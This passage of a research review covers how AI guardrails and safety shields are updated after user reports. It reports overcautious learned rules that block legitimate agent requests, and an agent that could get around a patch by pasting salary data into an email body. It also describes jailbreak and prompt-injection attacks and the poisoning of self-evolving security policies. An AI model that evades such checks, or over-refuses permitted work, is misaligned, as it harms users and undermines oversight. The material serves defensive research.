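Much of this came from the imitations. Adding 1,000 per strategy cut the average share of attacks that the fine-tuned guardrail let through across both test sets from 12% to about 1.3%. It also roughly halved the failures of text patterns and the embedding classifier. The defensive suffix did better than fine-tuning and text patterns without imitations, but adding them barely helped it. Using a more capable imitator helped less than adding more imitations. Switching from the weakest imitator to the strongest cut the fine-tuned guardrail's failures by about 40%, though not steadily, and made little difference to the other methods.

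Some imitations were faulty, and at least one no longer contained the harmful request. Training the guardrail on such a prompt labelled as an attack teaches it to block something harmless.

All five updates increased false blocks on a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT queries, by amounts that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. The small increase from fine-tuning is less impressive because they had adjusted the guardrail's threshold to keep refusals at their previous rate, and because its harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test. They acknowledge that the guardrail may have partly adapted to that collection. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the harmless prompts that a hasty patch is most likely to block, those that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

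### Patches that people can read

A fine-tuned classifier doesn't contain a rule that an auditor could read or a manager could correct. Standard lists of harms also don't include a company's local rules, such as "do not promise refunds". Air Canada's chatbot offered customers refunds by mistake, and a tribunal held the airline to them.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, use the airline's case to argue for guardrails that receive a written policy along with each conversation. A patch is then an added or reworded sentence in the policy, and it takes effect with the next message. They trained their guardrail on 40,000 different policies so that it would learn to apply rules in general, and tested it on 543 conversations under rules it had never seen. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 73 out of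 100. The general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini scored 70, and Llama Guard 3, a guardrail built around fixed categories of harm, scored 13. A score of 73 still means many mistakes, so the guardrail may fail to apply a newly added rule.

The transport company Uber builds a slower process around the same idea. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks each customer request and each final reply against written lists of what a particular agent may and may not do. To change the lists, engineers edit a copy and test it on three sets of cases that played no part in the change: clear-cut examples, attacks and real traffic. After an independent reviewer approves the new version, it runs in "shadow mode", where its verdicts have no effect. It then applies to a limited share of traffic before it takes over completely. The gap that the change is meant to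 close stays open until these steps are finished. Because the lists are configuration and not program code, engineers can replace them without touching the model and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

Pal and colleagues also compared ways of writing the lists, using 2,000 messages to and from four fictional agents for office work, team chat, banking and travel:

| What the guardrail was given | False allows | False blocks |
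|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of what is allowed | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised once in light of its errors | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Only a list of what is forbidden | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Lists of what is allowed and what is forbidden | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The revision used errors from the same messages it was then scored on. When Pal and colleagues repeated the exercise using one half of the messages for revision and the other for scoring, false allows still fell from 11.0% to 4.8%, so the improvement was not just a result of this overlap.

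The list of forbidden requests caught 87% of deliberate attacks but only 14.5% of requests that fell outside the agent's job. This weakness matters when patching from reports, because the obvious response to a complaint is to forbid something. The salary email resembles an out-of-scope request, since nobody was attacking anything. A clearer statement of who may receive personnel data would probably help more than another prohibition.

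In production, Uber's guardrail has a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. But it doesn't inspect what the agent does between the request and the reply, which is when an office agent sends its email. This design could therefore miss the leak no matter how well the lists were written.

### Finding gaps before anyone complains

A quick patch is of little use if the report takes a month to arrive, and several groups have tried to detect gaps directly from the guardrail's traffic. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) flags prompts that are statistically unlike its training data and trains on them. This might work because a guardrail can miss a harmful request when its form is unfamiliar. In a preliminary test, an older version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When the same prompts were disguised in three ways, it caught only 12%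 to 50%, depending on the disguise. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best defence against a new attack after two training updates, although the slowest case took 38.

*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a general safety check alongside its own specialised rules, and records a possible gap in those rules when only the general check flags a conversation. It then generates harder versions of that conversation and rewrites its rules to handle them. On 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight gaps, made five changes and raised its F1 score from 86 to 93 without human help. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, although the paper mentions a held-out set, the published algorithm computes both scores on the conversations in which it searched for gaps.

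Both methods would probably miss the salary email, because its form is ordinary and a general safety check would not flag one colleague sending another a spreadsheet. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that AdaptiveGuard may never detect harmful content that looks like normal traffic, and that Lattice cannot discover anything that its general check also misses.

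### Rapid response as company routine

Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has updated its guardrail mainly through an automated process since April 2026. Before that, analysts collected examples of a new threat, annotators labelled data and engineers retrained the model, and the team handled three or four new threats a month. The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, with about two hours of human work, and resolved 14 of 15 new threats in two months.

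A person still has to confirm each threat, and the process needs at least 30 examples of it. Some come from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. Others come from a program that looks for clusters of conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. Several language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new topic, every harmless example is on that topic too. A request for betting advice is paired with a request for help to stop gambling, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking all mention of gambling.

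An office could use this pairing even with a single report. For each invented email that sends a salary file to the wrong colleague, the model would write another that sends it to the payroll clerk or to the employee concerned. Someone who knows the office would have to check the pairs, because they contain the distinction the original rule lacked.

Sangfor also corrects for the direction of the guardrail's mistakes. On an unfamiliar topic, a guardrail tends to block nearly everything or allow nearly everything, and training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples doesn't fix this. The process therefore finds the examples that the deployed guardrail gets wrong and gives them more weight in training.

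Companies can also get reports earlier. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and cite the one that Anthropic expanded in 2024. A bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to disclose it before others misuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws lessons from deploying classifier guardrails, adds that human attackers must keep testing an updated system, because developers who rely on automated tests alone can fit the guardrail too closely to a small set of cases. During the paper's own tests, faults in the surrounding software allowed jailbreaks that retraining the classifier would not have prevented.

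### The attacker moves on

Critics object that an attacker who finds one gap closed will look for another. One of the Firefox exploits could use three separate flaws. Each time ClearView patched one, the same attack reached the next unchanged, so a complete repair took twelve attacks. A determined attacker can also study the repair process, and Peng and colleagues concede that someone who knows how a guardrail updates may be able to design attacks around it.

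An attacker could also submit false reports to try to make the guardrail block a competitor's customers or accept a real violation. ClearView's test excluded dishonest participants. Uber limits how many examples any one source can contribute, and other systems require a minimum amount of evidence before a new rule takes effect.

Proponents reply that fixed defences also fail, and then stay broken until somebody repairs them. They focus on how long each gap stays open. Suppose attackers find a new gap every ten days. If each takes a week to close, the guardrail has a known gap 70% of the time, compared with 10% if each takes a day. A broad patch also forces the attacker to invent a new strategy, since small changes to the old one mostly fail. Peng and colleagues' results on altered attacks support this, though they wrote the alterations before seeing how the patched guardrail responded.

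In Uber's tests, Pal and colleagues also had several language models attack the guardrail over multiple turns, responding to what it did. The attackers had different amounts of inside knowledge. Even when they had the complete list of allowed requests, the guardrail blocked more than 85% of attempts. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so people willing to write them might succeed more often.

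Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful output can do great damage, and is more suitable where harm builds up over many exchanges. For example, a company will survive one colleague seeing a salary file, though the leak is embarrassing and perhaps unlawful. Once the file is on a public website, it cannot be recalled, and a patch an hour later doesn't help the people listed in it.

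Most omitted constraints in an office involve no attacker. Employees who ask for a report aren't searching for holes in the guardrail, so a closed gap is more likely to stay closed. But the agent itself may get around a patch without intending to. If the patch blocks only attachments, the agent could paste the salary figures into the body of the email instead.

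## Rebuilding a shield without losing its guarantee

A patch that stops salary figures from being sent as attachments will pass every test if nobody thinks to try pasting the figures into an email. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, think a new constraint is worth having only if engineers can still prove that the updated layer enforces every constraint, old and new.

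Engineers therefore have to recompute the shield with the new rule in it, rather than append the rule to the existing shield. They may discover that it contradicts an older rule, or that the running system can no longer avoid breaking the new rule.

### From rules to a set of safe states

The first step is to turn each rule into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the permitted events. Bloem and colleagues use three ordinary states for the traffic lights at the farm road (highway green, farm road green, both red), plus an error state that every forbidden output leads to. When there are several rules, engineers merge the automata into one. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2016) do this for a surveillance drone with six rules. For example, the drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps and reach its landing site within ten steps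 of a low-battery warning.

The next stage treats the shield's task as a game. At each step the environment chooses what happens (an emergency vehicle approaches, the battery runs low) and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches an error state, whatever the environment does. To find the states from which it can win, an algorithm starts with S₀, all the states that break no rule, and repeats one operation:

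Sₙ₊₁ = the states in Sₙ with at least one action whose every possible outcome is also in Sₙ

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the *safe set*, known in the literature as the winning region. From any state in this set, the system can obey every rule forever. The shield blocks exactly the actions that might lead out of the set.

This catches dangers that checking only the next state would miss. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed.

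### A forbidden cell ahead

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives along a lane of numbered cells, one cell per step. When it brakes, it comes to rest in the next cell. The shield initially allows every action in the lane. A fire officer then reports that cell 5 is an emergency exit, which the vehicle must never enter.

| State when the rule arrives | If it drives on | If it brakes or stays put | What the new shield does |
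|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in cell 1 or 2 | Can still stop in time | Stops in cell 2 or 3 | Allows both |
| Moving in cell 3 | Reaches cell 4 too fast to stop | Stops in cell 4 | Forces it to brake |
| Moving in cell 4 | Enters cell 5 | Comes to rest in cell 5 | Nothing: it is too late |
| Stopped in cell 1 or 2 | Can still stop in time | Stays where it is | Allows both |
| Stopped in cell 3 | Reaches cell 4 too fast to stop | Stays where it is | Keeps it stopped |
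| Stopped in cell 4 | Enters cell 5 | Stays where it is | Keeps it stopped |

The algorithm removes "moving in cell 4" in its first round because both actions from that state end in cell 5. In the second round, a vehicle moving in cell 3 can no longer drive on, but it can still brake, so the algorithm keeps that state. Seven of the eight states before the exit remain in the safe set.

A new rule can never enlarge the safe set. It removes some states directly, which may leave others without a safe action. Cano and colleagues use this to save work when a car has to respect limits on its speed, acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changes. They solve for one limit at a time and search only among the states that remained safe under the previous one.

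A rule that looks harmless can also empty the set. Suppose the lane already has a rule against stopping, so that deliveries don't block traffic. A vehicle in cell 3 then has no permitted action, because driving on is fatal and the rule forbids braking. Once cell 3 is removed from the set, a vehicle in cell 2 has no safe action either, so cell 2 is removed, and then cell 1. Either rule alone is easy to obey. The two Singapore driving rules that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe, on passing parked vehicles and on double white lines, conflict in the same way when the lane is too narrow.

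The shields of Bloem and colleagues guarantee both safety and that they will stop interfering within a fixed number of steps after a correction. A rule can put either guarantee at risk. Humphrey and colleagues found that no shield could provide the second one for their drone. After the shield sends the drone out of the restricted zone, the planner may keep issuing directions as if the drone were still inside. The drone can't follow them from its actual position, so the shield has to correct them too, possibly without end. Humphrey and colleagues kept all six safety rules and weakened the second guarantee. Their shield returns control as soon as possible if the planner cooperates, but doesn't guarantee a deadline.

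### Combining shields while the system runs

Recomputing a shield takes time, and the vehicle in cell 3 has only one step in which to brake. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do most of the computation before deployment. Designers list every constraint that might apply and compute a small shield for each. Once the system learns which constraints do apply, a program combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow, then deleting dead ends (states with no allowed action) until none are left.

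When a vehicle is moving in cell 3 of the lane, the shield for cell 5 allows only braking, and the shield against stopping allows only driving on. No action satisfies both, so cell 3 is a dead end, and deleting it makes cells 2 and 1 dead ends too. A program that didn't delete dead ends would let the vehicle drive from cell 1 into a position with no permitted action. Corsi and colleagues prove that, once the dead ends are deleted, the combined shield allows exactly what a shield computed from scratch would allow.

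They tested the method on a simulated robot that sees only a small square around itself and must avoid obstacles as they come into view. On the coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement would take 2^400 computations, whereas the dynamic method needs 400 small shields. Preparing the small shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 on the finest. Updating the shield during operation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which was up to five times faster than recomputing it.

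The shields kept the robot safe in all 70 randomly generated tasks, consistent with the proof. But the simulated robot chooses an action every tenth of a second, and a real robot acting at that rate would have to wait for the slower updates, which some vehicles can't do. The robot also got stuck in some simulations. Corsi and colleagues call this a known issue with shields and leave it for future work.

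The program must also switch to a new shield only when the robot is inside that shield's safe set. For this *safe handover*, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's view as forbidden, so that the current shield can always keep the robot inside the area it can see. When the view changes, the program computes a new shield and switches to it if the robot's current state is in the new shield's safe set. Otherwise, the program keeps the old shield and tries again at the next step. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a permitted action and that the action is safe, provided that the obstacles don't move.

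The same precaution would help a vehicle that could see two cells ahead. It would always drive slowly enough to stop within the visible part of the lane, so it would see the exit from cell 3 and brake. But this works because the designers knew in advance that cells might be forbidden. If a complaint reveals a kind of constraint that nobody listed, the vehicle can't fall back on the old shield, which would let it drive into cell 5 as before.

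### When the specification is wrong about the world

A shield can also lose its guarantee without anyone adding a rule. Many specifications guarantee the system's behavior only if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. In a standard example, a controller must run a mine's water pump when the water is high, but must not run it when methane is present because of the risk of an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the proof no longer covers anything the controller does.

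Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that repairs such specifications during operation:

1. A monitor compares events with the assumptions and pauses the agent when one of them fails.
2. A learning program weakens that assumption until it fits what happened.
3. A synthesis program checks whether any controller could still satisfy all the guarantees.
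4. If none could, the synthesis program works out how the environment would force a failure, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until that sequence of events no longer breaks them.
5. The synthesis program computes a new shield, and the agent resumes.

In the mine, the repair changes "pump when the water is high" to "pump when the water is high and there is no methane." Agents with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees in every test, while agents with fixed shields failed. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification was equally safe but ran the pump less economically.

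Georgescu and colleagues also tested the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, by making the submarine's oxygen suddenly run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair dropped two of the rescue goals and kept the rule that the oxygen must never reach zero. The submarine then obeyed that rule in every test, but its average score was about 59, compared with 225 in training.

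According to a corollary in the paper, the agent's current state always lies in the repaired shield's safe set. The repair achieves this by weakening the guarantee. In the cell 4 problem, nothing could stop the vehicle in time, so a repair could only change "never enter cell 5" to "never enter cell 5 unless already moving in cell 4." The new shield would then enforce that weaker rule perfectly. Similarly, the perfect results in the mine are for guarantees weaker than the originals.

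### Ruling out empty repairs

If weakening were unrestricted, a program could always succeed by assuming nothing and promising nothing. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, set four conditions for a valid repair:

- The new assumptions must allow for the behavior that broke the old ones.
- They must be weaker than the old ones, so that they still allow everything the old ones did.
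- The new guarantees must be the same as the old ones or weaker.
- Some controller must be able to satisfy the new guarantees whenever the new assumptions hold.

The empty specification meets all four, so Georgescu and colleagues add an order of preference. They prefer the repair with stronger guarantees when two repairs make the same assumptions, and the one with stronger assumptions when the guarantees are the same. The empty specification therefore ranks below any repair that keeps something.

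Preferring strong assumptions is unusual, since engineers normally want a system to work under the weakest assumptions possible. But a repair starts from a single surprising event, and there are many ways to generalise from it. If a program weakens the assumptions in the wrong way, it will have to weaken them again after the next surprise. By then they may allow so much that the program has to give up a guarantee it could otherwise have kept.

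In one of their cases, a circuit called an arbiter decides which of two devices may use a shared connection, and its specification assumes that the arbiter is always active. The arbiter then becomes inactive, which violates the assumption. An earlier repair method deleted the assumption, along with the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants no access. Weakening the assumption to "the arbiter always becomes active again eventually" preserves every guarantee.

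Sometimes the order of preference doesn't determine which repair to choose. A program that may only delete rules can repair the mine's specification by deleting either the methane rule, so that the pump runs continuously, or the high-water rule, so that it never runs. Neither set of guarantees is logically stronger than the other, and choosing between them requires knowing what methane does. Georgescu and colleagues would keep both repairs and ask a person to choose.

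They tested their method on five standard specifications, including the arbiter, the mine and a lift. In all five, it kept every original guarantee and found a repair that they rank above the result of deleting rules. The mine result is somewhat suspect, because no controller can obey both pump rules when high water and methane are present together. A repair that keeps both rules must therefore assume that the controller can prevent that combination. This assumption fits the one event observed, but the next event may violate it.

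The program also had to go through 4,571 candidate specifications to arrive at one for the mine. Georgescu and colleagues say this is too slow for use at runtime, and suggest that engineers prepare repairs in advance for failures they can foresee.

Neither repair method can add a prohibition, because both only weaken what is already there. When a user flags the salary email, no assumption about the environment has failed, so the monitor would not react. Such a method could help later if the new rule, once written, conflicts with an old one.

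### Who writes the formula

The new rule must refer to things that the shield observes. Suppose the office shield knows only whether a file is marked confidential and whether the recipient works for the company. No formula built from those two facts can distinguish an unmarked salary file from a project schedule when both go to a colleague. Engineers would have to add a variable for whose data the file contains, and a way to determine its value for every file. If a classifier does that, the proof depends on the classifier's labels being correct, so a mislabelled salary file can still go out.

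A shield also needs a longer history to enforce some rules. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield that limits acceleration must store the last two positions, plus one more for each further level of change, such as how fast acceleration changes. A shield that checks only the current email couldn't enforce a limit of one salary file per recipient per day, however well someone wrote the formula.

The formula also has to express the right constraint, because a proof about attachments doesn't cover pasted text. Inverse constraint learning could produce candidate formulas from the clerk's ordinary email, but a person would have to decide which one matches the complaint.

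A count of violations won't reveal every mistake either. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot whose safety layer recorded no violations because it replaced every action with "do not move." A wiring error in the software had made the layer check positions that the robot never occupied. The robot completed none of its tasks, but the acceptance test missed this because it counted only violations and delays.

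Proponents of shields accept that people must supply the formula, but point out that it has to cover only a few critical properties. Bloem and colleagues add that their shields work with any agent, regardless of its internal design. The proof still holds if engineers replace the agent, and when they add a rule, they have to certify only the shield.

Proponents can also point out that if the safe set is empty, engineers learn that the rules for the lane are incompatible while the vehicle is still in the depot, before anyone is harmed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues think that using formal methods to examine assumptions and find conflicting requirements is often more useful than the proof itself. The repairs are also readable, since the 2025 system by Georgescu and colleagues records which assumption failed and which guarantees the program removed. A manager can then object if they think it removed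 the wrong rescue goals.

These advantages matter most for machines that can't stop immediately. An office agent can nearly always decline to send an email, so the safe set for a list of prohibitions will rarely be empty. Conflicts arise mainly when the agent also has duties, such as answering an employee who asks for her own payslip. The main difficulty in an office is writing the rule, so some researchers have language models draft executable rules from the reports.

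## Letting a new rule act only after checks and evidence

A language model can turn a complaint into a rule within seconds, but the rule may be wrong. The user who flagged the salary email may not have known that the recipient was standing in for the payroll clerk, or the model may have drafted too broad a rule, such as a ban on all internal attachments. Some researchers have therefore built guardrails that store each new rule at once but don't let it affect decisions until it has passed certain checks and enough cases support it.

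Caution is warranted with new rules because reports are few, so a single one can shape many later decisions, and some reports are mistaken. A model may also learn little from ordinary complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a model trained on negative feedback from real conversations improved on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

### A checklist that edits itself

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025), an early adaptive guardrail, imposes no such delay. It keeps a list of safety checks for each kind of action. Before an agent moves a file, for example, one check might be whether the move would overwrite a file of the same name. Two copies of the same language model maintain the list. The Analyzer looks up the checks stored for similar actions and rewords them, merges duplicates or adds new ones. The Executor carries out the checks, by reasoning or by running a tool,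 and deletes any that are redundant, mistaken or likely to block legitimate work.

On a test of web-browsing agents, the stored checks raised the score of a guardrail built on GPT-4o-mini from 67.9 to 84.1, and one built on the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 95.6 to 99.1. But when Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of the cases, accuracy varied by about eight points with GPT-4o-mini and about one point with Claude. A new check applies starting with the action that prompted it, and only the two copies of the model judge its quality. A bad early check can therefore affect later cases.

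### Scoring a rule by the evidence behind it

LiSA leaves the guardrail, a small language model, unchanged and adds a memory of rules in plain English. At the end of each day, a larger model reads the cases that the guardrail misjudged and their corrected verdicts, then writes at most three *broad rules*. In one simulation, one rule allowed people in confidential roles to share public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclosed nothing protected.

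Kim and colleagues count the cases that agree with each rule (its supports) and the cases that disagree (its contradictions). The share of agreeing cases would be a poor measure, because a rule with one support and no contradictions would have the same perfect record as a rule with a hundred. They instead treat the rule's reliability, the probability that it gives the right verdict on a future case, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Before any evidence arrives, every value is equally likely. After s supports and c contradictions, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

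reliability ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The rule's score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that the reliability exceeds with 95% probability. For a rule with no contradictions, this works out as:

score = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

| Supports, with no contradictions | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

A broad rule takes effect once its score reaches 0.55. To reach that score, a rule needs five supports if it has no contradictions, about seven if it has one, and about fifteen if it has five. The rule about public information had 170 supports, two contradictions and a score of 0.964.

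The threshold is less strict than it may look. Kim and colleagues prove that, if their model of the evidence holds, an active rule's expected error rate is at most 50%. This bound is the sum of the 45% error rate that the threshold allows and the 5% chance that the rule's reliability is below the threshold. Most rules should do much better. A rule with exactly five supports and no contradictions has an expected error rate of one in seven.

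A new rule's early score also depends partly on which kind of mistake was common that day. The larger model drafts its rules from the whole day's reports at once, and each rule starts with one support for every report that day whose corrected verdict matches its own, whatever the report was about. Suppose users report the salary email and five unrelated leaks on the same day. A new rule against sending salary files outside payroll starts with six supports and takes effect the next morning, although only one report concerned salaries. If users also report four false blocks that day, the rule starts with four contradictions as well and stays inactive.

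### Opposite rules for similar cases

A broad rule can be right in general and wrong for a cluster of similar cases. Exceptions can fix only the cases the rule gets wrong, so if a rule covers 10% of all cases and is wrong for 30% of those, even perfect exceptions can fix at most 3% of all cases. LiSA therefore looks for exceptions only where the reports disagree. It groups past cases by meaning, finds the groups that contain both verdicts, and writes *local rules* for each side that list how the allowed cases differ from the blocked ones.

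One such group concerned whether someone could mention that a man called Ben had attended a public lecture. This was usually acceptable for an ordinary lecture or an interfaith dialogue, but not for a meeting of a fringe group with radical beliefs. In the office, two reports might be enough to produce two local rules, one about the salary file sent to the wrong colleague and one about a salary file that the guardrail kept from payroll.

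LiSA sets no minimum score for local rules. Kim and colleagues argue that a threshold would suppress the boundaries these rules are meant to mark. LiSA gives the guardrail's model the rules and their counts, and the model determines which rules apply.

The researchers simulated deployment on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful agent tasks. On the privacy benchmarks, the guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days, and the researchers tested it on 500 other cases after each daily update. The F1 score (from 0 to 1), averaged over the two verdicts and the three benchmarks, was 0.818 without learning and 0.962 with LiSA. It was 0.857 with AGrail and 0.936 with a method that had broad rules but no threshold or local rules.

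Without local rules, LiSA's score fell to 0.931. Without the evidence threshold, it was 0.959, but the results varied about twice as much between runs. So when every report is correct, waiting for evidence adds almost nothing on average. How well the rules are drafted matters more. When Kim and colleagues had the small model write the rules instead of the large one, LiSA's score dropped to 0.915, below the 0.925 it scored with neither local rules nor a threshold.

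### Rules that a program can check

Nguyen and colleagues kept the evidence threshold but changed how rules are represented. In VEPA, a language model translates each proposed action into a *typed event*, a form with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each part has fields whose values come from a fixed list that includes "unknown". A rule lists the values it applies to and gives a verdict, such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external." A program then applies the rules to the form, taking about a quarter of a millisecond per rule. If no rule applies, a fallback, such as an ordinary language-model guardrail, decides.

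After each batch of feedback, a larger model proposes changes to the rules. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split one that is too broad, or merge several that overlap. A program then compares every pair of rules with opposite verdicts and rejects the proposal if any event could match both. Suppose the existing rules allow project schedules to go to colleagues, and the model proposes to block all internal attachments. The program returns an event that both rules cover, a schedule attached to an email to a colleague, so that the model can avoid the conflict in its next proposal. The check considers one action at a time, so it would not reveal that two prohibitions leave the agent with no permitted action a few steps later, which computing a shield would reveal.

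A proposal can be free of conflicts and repair the reported failures but still break decisions that were right before. VEPA therefore gives each proposal two scores between 0 and 1, for how well it handles past failures and how well it preserves past successes. The model generates up to 30 proposals per update, each building on an earlier one that no other proposal beats on both scores. VEPA then chooses the proposal whose lower score is highest. A proposal with 0.7 for repairs and 0.8 for preservation would beat one with 0.9 and 0.6, because its lower score is 0.7 rather than 0.6.

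The chosen rules still have no effect until they meet a limit on risk. VEPA uses the same kind of calculation as LiSA, but for a rule's error rate instead of its reliability, so supports and contradictions change places:

error rate ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

A rule takes effect when the median of this distribution is at most 5%. That requires 13 supports if there are no contradictions, about 32 if there is one and about 51 if there are two. If later contradictions raise the median above 5%, VEPA deactivates the rule.

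This is stricter than LiSA's requirement of five supports, but after 13 supports there is still a 49% chance that the rule's true error rate is above 5%. It would take 58 supports to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could take effect after little feedback. They also acknowledge that the counts are biased in the rule's favour, because VEPA tests a new rule on all the labelled events it has stored, including those the model used to draft the rule. Counting only later events would remove this bias but delay the rule further.

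Researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent runs from three benchmarks of safety and security failures. By the final round, active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. On the covered events, VEPA's F1 score was 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, which was 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best competing method. This comparison favors VEPA because it leaves out the events for which VEPA had no rule. But VEPA also came first when the researchers mixed the three benchmarks, sent uncovered events to a language model and counted every decision.

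Removing the program that checks for invalid and conflicting rules lowered the final score by 0.13, and removing the evidence limit lowered it by 0.03. The evidence limit improved the score even though each rule it held back left more events without an active rule, which the test counted as mistakes.

### Sentences or code

Four researchers worked on both LiSA and VEPA, so VEPA is partly a criticism of their own earlier design. They object that nobody can tell whether two rules in ordinary English conflict until a language model applies both to a particular case. Checking for regressions is also awkward, because it requires rerunning the model on old cases, and its answers may vary. In LiSA, the model can also skip or override any retrieved rule, even one with 170 supports. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into mistakes with VEPA, compared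 with 8.5% with LiSA.

However, rules written in English can use distinctions that no designer anticipated. For example, LiSA's local rules about the lecture depend on what kind of event Ben attended. VEPA could make that distinction only if its designers had provided a field for it, and the fields stay fixed during deployment.

The salary example is harder still because the one rule that handled all seven cases has to compare the recipient with the subject of the data. It allows personnel data to go to the person it concerns. VEPA's conditions compare a field only with a list of fixed values, not with another field. Its designers would have to add a field for whether the recipient is the subject, and the language model would have to fill it in correctly.

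VEPA's guarantees don't cover mistakes in filling in the form, just as a shield's guarantees don't cover mistakes by the classifier it relies on. An attacker could cause such mistakes by planting misleading text in a document. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking more fields directly from trusted records of what the agent is doing. For example, an office could look up the recipient's department in the staff directory, but it would probably still need a model to recognise a salary table.

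*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that executable rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks. Many of these requirements need only a simple check, such as one that stops an agent from cancelling a flight that has already flown. The researchers caution that the benchmarks do not fully reflect commercial practice. A company can also combine executable rules with a language model. When an event occurs that no rule covers, VEPA passes it to a language model and includes the executable rules as guidance.

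### When reports are wrong

To see how mistaken reports affect learning, Kim and colleagues reversed the verdict in some reports before the guardrails learned from them. The table gives the F1 scores on the final day.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | About 10% reversed | About 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Stored cases, no rules | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
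| Broad rules, no threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

A wrong report does the most damage when it becomes a general rule, because the rule then affects many later decisions. This explains why the method with broad rules and no threshold lost more than the method that only stores cases. The best evidence for delaying new rules comes from the tests with 20% of the reports reversed, where LiSA scored 0.854 without its threshold, 0.883 with a threshold based on the plain share of supporting cases, and 0.917 with the Beta score.

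VEPA also performed well when Nguyen and colleagues reversed 10% of the feedback. On the events its rules covered, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA. LiSA no longer had its large lead over AGrail, so that lead may depend on the benchmark.

In both experiments, errors were independent, which is the easiest case for a threshold. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong, five independent reports will all be wrong about once in 3,000 times. But if a sales team files all five because the same block annoyed everyone, the reports are right or wrong together, and the chance that all five are wrong is 20%.

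### When reports are hostile

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a simple attack on the feedback by corrupting 10% of the labels, all in cases of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. VEPA still improved from 0.68 to 0.83, and the best competitor reached 0.81. These scores cover the whole mixed stream, so they don't show how well VEPA still recognised prompt injection.

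However, an attacker doesn't need to falsify labels. *OEP* (2026) describes how agents that learn from experience can pick up lessons that are correct where they learned them but wrong elsewhere. Defences that learn from attacks have a similar weakness. One such defence, described in *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), turns harmful episodes into reusable security policies. It reduced the success rate of prompt injection on a standard benchmark to 0.42%, compared with 3.7% for the best alternative.

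But Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that one successful attack could lead this system to adopt a rule that was far too broad. The system kept blocking the attack, but the agent's success rate on related legitimate requests fell from 100% to 36%. They also observed over-restrictive rules without any attacker, when the system mistook a legitimate action, such as adding an internal colleague, for a harmful one.

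Waiting for more cases would not necessarily prevent an overly broad rule from being accepted, because the rule would correctly block each new attack and so gain further support. The problem shows only when someone labels legitimate requests that the rule would also block. Noor and Jiang therefore had a model invent such requests and tested each new rule on them before accepting it. In a separate set of runs, this check raised success on legitimate requests to 88%, after it had fallen to 52%. Giving the drafting model one matched harmless example raised it from 52% to 82%. Some refusals remained because the agent applied a correctly limited rule too cautiously, a mistake that executable rules would avoid.

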